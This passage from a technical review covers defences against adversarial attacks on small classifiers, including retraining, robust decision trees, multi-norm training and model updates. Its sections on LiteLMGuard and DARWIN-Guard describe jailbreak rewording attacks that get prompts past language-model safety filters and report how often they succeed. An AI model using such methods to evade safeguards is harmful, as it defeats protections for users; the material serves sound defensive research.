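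For an attack to be realistic, the altered malware must still work, and the alterations must survive any cleaning that takes place before classification. Grosse and colleagues added entries to an app's manifest, which a defender may be able to remove before the classifier processes the app.

### Network traffic with a third label

Retraining cut the average success rate of attacks on Alatawi's traffic detectors from 0.56 to 0.25. The study used 6.3 million records and 15 types of model. The network that supplied all the attacks had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. With 40 input features, such a network would have about 14,000 weights, few enough to fit on a microcontroller.

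The effect varied greatly between attacks. The table shows the share of attacked records that each defence classified as normal traffic.

| Attack | Ensemble without attacked data | Retrained single models, average | Retrained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |
| ZOO | Not stated | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Retraining stopped nearly all PGD and FGSM attacks. But the retrained single models missed 39% of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner records, while an ensemble that had never trained on attacks missed only 9%. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't establish that retraining caused the extra misses, but it does show that an average can hide serious weaknesses. The retrained ensemble had the best average, 0.03, though ZOO still evaded it more than a quarter of the time. Before retraining, that ensemble's average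 was 0.41 according to the paper's abstract but 0.56 according to its results section.

The retrained models had a third label, "Adversarial", so they learned partly to detect altered records and partly to recognise malicious traffic despite the alterations. The alterations were easy to recognise, as a second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight attacks had produced a record, and almost perfect for PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and ZOO.

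Some of these signs may come from impossible values. Alatawi changed the scaled features without requiring the result to match real packets, so an altered record could contain the equivalent of 3.7 packets. A detector can learn to flag such a record, but a real attacker could never send it. The training and test attacks also came from the same network with the same settings. Before relying on the third label, a maker should test it on altered traffic that real packets could produce, ideally from an attack left out of training.

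### Robust decision trees

Decision trees suit small devices because classifying an input takes only a few comparisons. They also allow a form of robust training that needs no attacked samples.

An ordinary decision tree chooses each split by how well it separates the classes. Suppose benign samples have the values 0.10, 0.20 and 0.48 for some feature, and malicious ones have 0.52, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.50 separates them perfectly. But if an attacker can move any value by 0.05, the samples at 0.48 and 0.52 can both cross it, which makes two errors. A threshold of 0.30 misclassifies the benign sample at 0.48 even without an attack, but no sample can cross it, so the worst case is one error. A robust splitting rule compares the worst cases and chooses 0.30. Real methods also compare worst cases, but with a finer measure than the number of errors.

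The maker might instead add an attacked malicious sample at 0.47 and retrain with the ordinary rule, but this would produce a new threshold with its own vulnerable samples nearby. The robust rule checks every permitted move for every candidate threshold, so it performs the inner maximisation while building the tree. However, it does this one split at a time, which doesn't guarantee the most robust tree overall.

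Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on six data sets, using at most 10,000 samples from each. Groot and Robust RF are random forests with robust splitting rules, and Robust Boost is a robust form of boosting. Each entry lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, then training time on one processor core.

| Method | Malware prediction | Card-fraud detection | Ionosphere (radar signals) |
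|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 58% / 41% / 0.6 s | 77% / 10% / 0.3 s | 92% / 83% / 0.2 s |
| Groot | 59% / 58% / 3.2 s | 77% / 76% / 2.5 s | 94% / 92% / 0.5 s |
| Robust RF | 60% / 57% / 4.1 s | 76% / 73% / 2.2 s | 94% / 88% / 0.3 s |
| Robust Boost | 60% / 60% / 442 s | 78% / 78% / 2,823 s | 92% / 90% / 36 s |

Groot and Robust RF gave most of the benefit with a few seconds of training. Robust Boost was slightly more robust on the two larger tasks but took over a hundred times as long to train. On the other three data sets, ordinary forests with well-chosen settings were about as robust as the specialised ones. Adding random noise to the training data was unreliable. On German credit records, it gave the highest clean accuracy, 78%, but the lowest robust accuracy, 50%.

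These robust scores are stronger evidence than those for neural networks because they come from a solver that can determine whether any successful attack exists within the budget. For Groot and Robust RF, this check took 10 to 100 times as long as training, and the time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. A forest small enough to store on a microcontroller is therefore also easier to check.

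The fraud result calls for some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose each attack budget so that attacks would fool an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. On the fraud data, attacks fooled the ordinary forest in the final comparison on 87% of such inputs. This forest was unusually fragile, which made the robust methods look better. The researchers also suspect that ordinary boosted trees appeared robust on this data set because they nearly always predicted the most common class.

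### Screening prompts on a phone

Some phones run small language models, and a separate text classifier can decide whether a prompt should reach the model. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built such a filter from ELECTRA, a language model with 15 million parameters. At 8 bits per weight, the filter would occupy about 15 MB, which is small for a phone but about 46 times the size of the MLPerf Tiny person detector. On three Android phones, it averaged about 135 milliseconds per prompt.

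The filter classified 97.75% of prompts correctly on its own test data. The error rates for the two classes were 2.92% and 1.61%, consistent with 7 mistakes in 240 prompts and 4 in 248. The paper doesn't specify which class it counts as positive, so either figure could be the false-alarm rate.

The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average when placed in front of seven small language models. It also correctly classified 94% of the prompts in two collections of harmful prompts, including some disguised by two published jailbreak methods, which reword a request to get past a model's safeguards. Because every prompt in those collections was harmful, the 94% figure does not measure how often the filter wrongly blocks harmless prompts.

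LiteLMGuard had no adversarial training, but its results don't show that such training is unnecessary. The jailbreaks in its tests were designed to fool language models, not the filter, so they were not adaptive attacks. Nakka and colleagues warn that a filter with fixed training may misjudge new kinds of prompt.

#### DARWIN-Guard's training loop

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, applied adversarial training to a prompt classifier called DARWIN-Guard. For each batch of harmful and harmless prompts, training proceeds as follows:

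1. An attacking program rewords each prompt up to 20 times, trying to make the current classifier give the wrong answer. For a harmful prompt that means "safe", and for a harmless one "unsafe".
2. It stops at the first rewording that succeeds. If none does, it keeps the last one.
3. A separate language model discards rewordings that have changed the task or the correct label.
4. The classifier trains on the rewordings and the original prompts, with equal weight on the two losses.

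This method follows the min-max idea but finds attacks by search instead of by gradient. Training ran for 20 rounds of 500 examples each, half rewordings and half original prompts, in batches of 32. The attacks were therefore about 15 weight updates old by the end of a round, which puts the method between image-style adversarial training and iterated retraining.

The classifier started from Qwen3Guard, a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts caught across nine benchmarks. All four training methods used the same number of samples.

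| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before this training | 84.7% |
| Stored rewordings from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Fresh rewordings, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| Fresh rewordings, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Fresh rewordings, strategies that adapt to the classifier | 95.0% |

The stored rewordings also came from an attacker with 200 strategies, so recomputing the attacks added 2.9 points. Letting the attacker adapt added another 2.5 points. Qi and colleagues list only one random seed, so part of these gains could be due to chance.

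Training on reworded harmless prompts reduced false alarms. DARWIN-Guard passed nearly all the prompts in six sets of ordinary questions and 97.6% of those in XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. It passed 80% of another harmless set, JBB-Benign. That rate fell to 59% without the harmless rewordings and to 25% without any harmless training prompts. Both changes increased the share of harmful prompts caught, so choosing a filter by that figure alone would have favoured one with many more false alarms.

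The benchmark scores don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The original Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine benchmarks, yet the study's own attacker got past it on 99.7% of them when allowed up to 60 tries each. Kinds of attack left out of training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of DARWIN-Guard and 26% of the time against the final one. Those prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could adjust them to the final version might do better.

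DARWIN-Guard is too large for most phones. Its weights would need about 8 GB at 8 bits each, the entire memory of the Samsung phone in the TinyML survey. At 4 bits they would still take half of it, and the language model that the filter protects needs memory too. The training loop runs on the maker's computers and could be applied to a model of LiteLMGuard's size, but neither study tried this. A classifier with 15 million parameters might gain less, since it has far less capacity to distinguish a disguised harmful prompt from an oddly worded harmless one.

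## Attacks not seen in training, and updates after release

When Qi and colleagues tested their prompt filter on kinds of attack they had left out of training, 26% of the attacks still succeeded. This figure is hard to apply to another classifier, because "unseen attack" can mean several things, and how much each defence should help depends on which is meant. The attacker may use a new algorithm but stay within the perturbation budget used in training. They may make a larger change, or one bounded by a different norm. Or they may alter the input in some other way, such as with a sticker, a rotation or a blur.

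### A new algorithm within the trained budget

Adversarial training targets the worst change to an input within the budget, whichever algorithm finds it. If PGD came close to that change during training, a new algorithm is unlikely to find one that is much worse. Retraining instead uses stored examples that one algorithm found, and another algorithm may find others. Even RAD's guarantee covers only the attack the maker ran.

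Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, compared adversarial training with purification, which cleans each input before classification. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks of about 36 million weights with perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack and a form of PGD designed for randomised defences. The adversarially trained networks were more robust across the two attacks than the purification methods.

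Even a classifier that withstands an attack not seen in training can lose a few points of accuracy. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 (11 million weights) with PGD, and its accuracy was 48.3% under 20-step PGD and 44.4% under AutoAttack. Some variants lost more, including SCORE, which changes the loss function to preserve clean accuracy and fell from 42.7% to 32.7%.

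### A larger budget

By the margin formula, a linear classifier whose absolute weights add up to 10 will correctly classify an input with a clean margin of 1 under any attack budget below 0.1. This limit varies between inputs, so accuracy should fall gradually as the budget grows, without a sudden drop just past the budget used in training.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, found this pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD.

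| Budget in training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Random, up to 8/255 | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% |

When the attacker's budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, the network trained at 4/255 lost almost 29 points of accuracy, but it still kept far more than an undefended one. Training at 8/255 gave the same robustness at 4/255 and 6.5 points more at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. A maker who is unsure of the attacker's budget can therefore train for the larger one, or compromise by drawing a random budget for each batch.

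Hou and Liu also propose a network that takes the attack budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift the values passed between layers, which adds 4.6% more weights. On CIFAR-10 it beat the specialised ResNet-18 at all four attack budgets, scoring 45.2% at 8/255 and 93.9% on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 34.0% at 8/255, below the specialised network's 36.8%. A device can't observe the attacker's budget, so the maker would have to fix this input in advance. The same model file could still be used in a door lock with a high setting and a toy with a low one.

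A retrained model has less reason to resist larger changes, because its stored examples cover only changes of the original size.

### A different norm

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in a picture by up to 8 brightness levels. An L2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change 16 values by 64 levels each and leave the other 3,056 unchanged. A network trained only on attacks within the L∞ budget has not been trained on changes this large to individual values.

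Lin and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack on a ResNet-50, which has about 24 million weights, using 512 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Training | Clean | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% |

With 512 pictures the standard error is about two points, so the L∞-trained network's 30-point drop is too large to be due to chance. The L2-trained network lost much less accuracy when the norm changed. One reason may be that the attacks used in its training could change every colour value by about 4.6 levels at once, so they included some of the changes an L∞ attack can make.

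An unseen attack's budget matters as much as its norm. Wang and colleagues' L∞-trained ResNet-18 scored 57.0% under an L2 attack with a budget of about 0.5, higher than its score under the L∞ attack it was trained to resist. A claim about whether robustness carries over to another norm therefore means little without both budgets.

Purification did better across norms in Lin and colleagues' tests, where their own method scored 73.2% and 67.0%. But it runs an optimisation for every input, so it is a poor fit for a small device.

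### A different kind of change

Warping an image by one pixel can be almost invisible, yet it can change brightness at the edge of an object by 100 levels. This is far outside the range of changes that adversarial training covers, so any protection against it is a side effect. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to measure this kind of protection, and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to attacks missing from their training.

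In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested networks of about 36 million weights on CIFAR-10 with twelve attacks, eight of them from ImageNet-UA at medium strength. The table shows a selection of their results.

| Attack | Trained on L2, 0.5 | Trained on L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 29.4% | 51.0% |
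| StAdv (shifts pixels slightly) | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| ReColor (changes colours across the picture) | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Pixelation | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Elastic warping | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Glitch | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| Worst of all twelve for each picture | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The two networks average 44% and 49% over the twelve attacks, but an attacker who could choose which attack to use would fool either network on almost every picture. The high scores are hard to attribute to adversarial training because the comparison includes no undefended network. Glitch may be a weak attack at this strength.

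Dai and colleagues did not test how adversarially trained networks respond to patches, rotations or blur. They cite *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of robustness to multiple attacks, as evidence that defences designed for unforeseen attacks do not reach high robustness across attacks.

Retraining has the practical advantage that it can use any attacked input the maker can produce, such as photographs of objects with stickers on them. How well the retrained classifier handles new attacks depends on how similar they are to the ones used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested this with BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights in its usual form, by retraining it as a spam filter on a few ways of disguising messages and comparing it with a version trained on all of them. On five similar disguises left out of training, it was at most 2.3 points worse. The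 gap was 4.0 points when the attacker reordered the text and 19.8 when the attacker replaced letters with characters that look the same to a reader but have different codes. A phone could convert these characters back to ordinary letters before classification, which may be easier than training for them.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training a classifier against every known attack has limits, because resisting one attack can require features that another exploits.

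For a linear classifier, an L∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features, so the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the margin by ε times that weight. Spreading the weight over many features therefore protects against the L1 attack, while concentrating it on a few strong features protects against the L∞ attack.

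Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid the conflict in one simple task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.02 for positive inputs and −0.02 for negative ones, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features then averages 200 for a positive input, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

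An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature, but it can lower every weak feature of a positive input by 0.04, which moves their sum from 200 to −200 on average. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2.

Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. After the L∞ attack, a positive input has a strong feature that equals +1 in 95% of cases and weak features that average −0.02. A negative input has the same distribution after the L1 attack flips its strong feature. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so any accuracy it gains on one is lost on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

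They prove a similar result for L∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. If the strong feature is a particular pixel, a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move it to any of 49 positions. A model that relies on the pixel's usual position fails when the image is shifted, and one that ignores all 49 positions must use the weak features, which the noise can reverse.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that this task is much simpler than real data. Photographs may contain features that survive both attacks, so the theorems prove that a conflict is possible but not how large it is in practice. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each attack alone.

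Gradient masking also occurred on MNIST. A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. L∞ training had made the network process pixels in a way that left gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks without useful gradients. A maker who trains on several norms should therefore also test with query attacks, even before converting the network to 8 bits.

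An attacker can also combine changes, for example by using half the noise budget and half the rotation budget. Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of noise bounded by different norms is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone, because the mixture reduces the margin by a weighted average of the two attacks' reductions. Mixing noise with rotation can be stronger than either alone, so a model that resists each separately may still fail.

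### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on several attacks. The "avg" strategy trains on every attack's version of each input, while "max" trains only on the version with the highest loss. Both run each attack separately from start to finish.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replied that part of the poor result came from this separation. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one attack from all the norms:

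1. From the current attacked input, take one trial step for each norm.
2. Pull each trial back within that norm's own budget.
3. Keep the trial with the highest loss and continue from there.

The attack can start with a small change to every pixel and switch to a large change in a few, which separate attacks can't do. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, accuracy under the worst of the three attacks was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the earlier strategies. On MNIST it was 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. These gains show that weak training attacks caused some of the apparent conflict, though some conflict may remain.

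Wang and colleagues propose a newer method, Generalist. It trains a separate copy of a network for each goal and keeps a running average of the copies' weights. After a period of independent training, it regularly resets the copies to that average. The finished model is the average, so it's no larger than an ordinary network. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, about 0.5 |
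|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Both norms, "avg" | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Generalist, both norms | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, both norms and clean data | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

Generalist improved all three scores over plain L∞ training when trained on both norms without clean data, but the gain may come partly from weight averaging. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 reached 50.5% under L∞ AutoAttack using weight averaging and only L∞ training, more than any method in the table. Wang and colleagues also report a "union" score of 55.7% for the version of Generalist trained on both norms, but this is the average of the two attack scores. If an attacker picks the better attack for each picture, accuracy can't exceed the lower score, 46.2%.

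The smallest defended network these studies trained on colour pictures was ResNet-18, which is too large for a microcontroller, so their results are untested on classifiers the size of the MLPerf Tiny models. The gains could easily be smaller for those classifiers, because resisting several attacks requires a more complicated decision boundary, and Ye and colleagues' smallest networks collapsed when trained against just one attack.

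### Updating the model for a new attack

If a new attack appears after release, the quickest response is to fine-tune the existing model on it. Dai and colleagues call repeated updates of this kind continual robust training, and show that the simplest form, fine-tuning on the new attack alone, can make the model less robust to earlier attacks. They trained a network on L2 attacks and then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on StAdv alone. Accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy under the L2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

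The original robustness fades because the new training loss no longer accounts for it, so training can change the weights in any way that lowers the loss on StAdv examples, even if the network becomes more sensitive to L2 perturbations. Retraining only on stored examples of the new attack has the same weakness. Thorsteinsson and colleagues saw a similar drop in robustness after fine-tuning on clean images.

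To limit the loss, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both the initial training and the updates:

λ max_{x′} ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)‖₂

Here *h* gives the raw class scores, *x*′ is any attacked version of *x* that the current training attack allows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but measures the straight-line (L2) distance between scores instead of the divergence between probabilities. It is called adversarial L2 regularisation, although it works with any attack, not only L2 attacks.

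They justify the penalty with a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. Apart from a sampling term, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the two attacks can move the class scores. If neither attack can move them much, both losses stay close to the loss on clean inputs. However, the penalty controls the distance only for the attack used in training. The bound doesn't guarantee that the distance for an unknown attack will also shrink, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

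The table shows the first update on CIFAR-10. "Mixed" updates use both L2 and StAdv examples, and the attack that has recently caused more errors is chosen more often.

| Stage | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial L2 training | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| The same, with penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Updated on StAdv alone | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
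| The same, with penalty | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| Mixed update | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 13.8% |
| The same, with penalty | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |

The penalty's largest benefit came before any update. It raised accuracy under StAdv, an attack not used in training, from 2.1% to 48.2%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. This matters most for devices that rarely or never receive updates. The gain depends on the penalty's strength, as a similar network with half the penalty scored only 17.4% under StAdv. Some of the improvement could be gradient masking, because the StAdv test was a single 20-step attack, which is less demanding than AutoAttack.

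An update that improves protection against known attacks can weaken it against attacks the maker doesn't yet know about. With the penalty, training the classifier to resist StAdv lowered its accuracy under L∞ attacks, which were still unknown to the maker, from 34.0% to between 15% and 21%.

Dai and colleagues then added L∞ and ReColor attacks in two further updates. After the last one, accuracy under the worst of the four attacks was:

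- 2.5% when each update used only the newest attack;
- 19.2% when each update used only the newest attack, with the penalty;
- 29.4% with mixed updates;
- 34.9% with mixed updates and the penalty;
- 36.0% when each update used the most damaging known attack for every picture, without the penalty.

Keeping the old attacks in the training data mattered more than the penalty. Mixed updates with the penalty came within about a point of the best score and were faster, because they compute only one kind of attack for each batch. The final update took 3.4 hours, including about one hour for the penalty, compared with 8.5 hours for the approach that scored 36.0%. Training a new network from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks gave 37.4%, and training from scratch was also better on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A classifier with 100,000 weights trains much faster than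 these networks, so its maker should try training from scratch on all known attacks before relying on updates.

Either approach requires the maker to keep the original training data, the 32-bit weights and working code for every earlier attack.

### Getting the update onto devices

The maker trains the new version on its own computers, converts it to 8 bits and tests the converted file. The device then has to receive and install it. On a slow radio link, the update arrives much sooner if the device can replace the model without replacing the whole program. At 10 kilobits per second, a 1 MB update containing both program and model takes about 14 minutes to send, while a 96 KB model alone takes about 80 seconds.

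Attackers can target the update channel, so the device should check a digital signature before it installs anything. Keeping the old model until the new one has started correctly also helps, if there is room for both. Some devices will miss the update and remain vulnerable to the old attack.

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, propose sending only a small correction. Their method leaves a 4-bit model unchanged and adds a module beside its last layer. If *u* is the list of features that reaches that layer, and *z* is the list of class scores it produces, the corrected scores are

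*z* + (α/*r*) *B* *A* *u*.

The matrix *A* reduces the features to *r* numbers, *B* turns these into one correction per class, and α is a fixed scale. With *d* features and *C* classes, the module has *r*(*d* + *C*) weights. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

The smallest module, with *r* = 4, is 6 KB and takes about five seconds to send over the same radio link. On a network of about 22 million weights, it raised accuracy on sketches, a style missing from training, from 64.6% to 65.3%, compared with 68.6% for the original 32-bit network. On pictures with severely altered contrast, a larger module raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.5%, compared with 39.5% for the 32-bit network. For three kinds of severe noise, the same network gained less than half a percentage point.

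Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tested natural corruptions and changes of style, not adversarial attacks. The module will probably help less against an attacker, because it can only reinterpret the features it receives. If an attack makes a cat's features match a dog's, no correction at the last layer can separate them. The researchers note a similar limit for compression, where the 2-bit model had lost so much information that the module added only 0.12 points.

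The saving is also smaller for smaller models. A classifier with 64 features and ten classes has only 640 weights in its last layer, so the maker could send a whole new layer in less than 1 KB. The module's compact form therefore helps a tiny device little, and the maker will probably have to replace the earlier layers too to improve robustness.

### When the device model exposes a server model

Some companies run a large classifier on a server and release a smaller version for phones. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that the smaller version can make the server model much easier to attack. An attacker who extracts the smaller model from a phone can compute its gradients and use them to guide queries to the server.

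Their server model was a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. The attacker had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and up to 4,000 queries per picture.

| Model the attacker holds | Average queries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% |
| 8-bit version of the server model | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned version of the server model | 15 | 100% |
| ResNet-18 distilled from the server model | 752 | 85% |
| MobileNetV2 trained separately | 656 | 87% |
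| SqueezeNet trained separately | 1,508 | 67% |
| New ResNet-50 trained separately | 864 | 82% |

The 8-bit version was almost as useful to the attacker as the server model. Separately trained models helped less, but still far more than having no model. An attacker with the same training data could train such a model without the company's help, so only part of the danger comes from publishing.

Results on commercial services were mixed. With Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the device and server models were functionally identical, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the device model gave no advantage in query attacks, which succeeded 20% of the time with it and 23% without. Hong and colleagues could only approximate the device model's gradients, and the server accepted only whole-number pixel values, so a better attack might have succeeded more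 often.

#### Mitigations

Hong and colleagues' main remedy is similarity-unpairing, which fine-tunes the device model so that its input gradients point in different directions from the server model's. It adds a penalty on the cosine similarity of the two gradients to the usual classification loss. The table compares similarity-unpairing with adversarial distillation.

| Device model | Its clean accuracy | Average queries | Attacks that succeeded |
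|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, no mitigation | 91% | 14 | 100% |
| 8-bit, unpaired | 91% | 1,132 | 74% |
| Distilled ResNet-18, no mitigation | 88% | 752 | 85% |
| Distilled ResNet-18, unpaired | 84% | 2,337 | 43% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial distillation | 72% | 2,398 | 44% |

After unpairing, attacks using the 8-bit model succeeded less often than the 82% possible with a separately trained ResNet-50. Reducing the success rate much further would have limited value, since an attacker with suitable data could use a separate model instead. Unpairing was much less effective on ImageNet, where attacks using the unpaired 8-bit model still succeeded 97% of the time after an average of 240 queries.

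Hong and colleagues also trained the server model adversarially before compressing it. Query attacks that used an 8-bit or pruned copy then succeeded 53% to 64% of the time and needed about 1,500 to 1,900 queries. But the adversarially trained models were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate, and attacks transferred from these copies did 80% to 100% as much harm as direct ones.

Hardening the device model can make it a better tool for attacking other robust models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed attacks on four smaller networks, including MobileNetV2, and transferred them to larger ImageNet networks at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the attacks came from ordinarily trained networks, but only 13.2% when they came from adversarially trained ones. Ordinarily trained targets kept 32.9% and 26.6%,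 respectively. Awad and colleagues attribute this to robust networks having similar features and therefore similar weaknesses. The device model's own robustness may still be worth having, but the company should measure how well attacks on it transfer to the server.

This also affects the choice of teacher in adversarial distillation. In Lee and Chung's comparison, 98% of the attacks on the most robust student transferred to its teacher. If that teacher also runs on the company's server, anyone who extracts the student has a good starting point for attacking the server's model. The company can avoid exposing the teacher in this way by distilling from a robust model that it doesn't use elsewhere.

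## What each defence costs

The most visible drawback of hardening a classifier is lower accuracy on clean inputs, as in Hong and colleagues' server models. Hardening also takes the maker training time and engineering work, and sometimes uses memory on the device.

### Clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how the same network scores after ordinary training, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost by making it robust. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* added this comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

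| Test setting | Robust models | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |

The two ranges, 3.5 to 17.5 points and 4.0 to 14.0, differ because just over half the matches are approximate. For 94 models, no ordinary score had been published for the same architecture, so the benchmark uses the score of a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. The abstract's statement that exact matching narrows the gap holds only for CIFAR-100, since the average loss on CIFAR-10 rose slightly.

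Even the exact matches are imperfect, because the scores for ordinary models come from published papers and public model collections, which used their own training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 setting also had extra training data, which probably hides part of the accuracy loss.

Most of these networks are far too large for a microcontroller, so the averages don't predict what a 96 KB classifier would lose. Ye and colleagues' smallest ResNet lost 27 points, while the CERN sensor classifier lost nothing. Losses from retraining vary just as widely in the studies above, from no significant loss on spam and digits to a fall to about 52% accuracy for a traffic detector.

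### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is for a task much like Tramèr and Boneh's. In this task, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the sum of many weak features has the right sign more than 99% of the time. As before, an L∞ attack can make the weak features of a positive input look like those of a negative one.

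Without an attacker, an input with a positive strong feature and mostly negative weak ones is almost certainly a negative input whose strong feature is misleading, and 5% of negative inputs are like this. An attacker can make 95% of positive inputs look the same. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it must misclassify one of them. Each point of clean accuracy lost on such inputs can raise robust accuracy by up to 95/5 = 19 points.

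If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error is *δ*, its robust accuracy is at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data can't remove this trade-off, because even the best classifier for clean inputs relies on the weak features.

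In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust, because people recognise a slightly altered photograph as easily as the original. They attribute the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training to limited data, and found that the gap between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew.

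Their theory shows how even a correctly labelled extra example can do harm. Suppose the true output equals the first of two features, the data so far contain no information about either, and training picks the smallest weights that fit. The weights are then (0, 0). Adding the example (1, 1) with its correct output of 1 changes them to (0.5, 0.5). This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0. If the second feature has more than three times the variance of the first in ordinary inputs, the average squared error rises. A few more examples in other directions would fix both weights.

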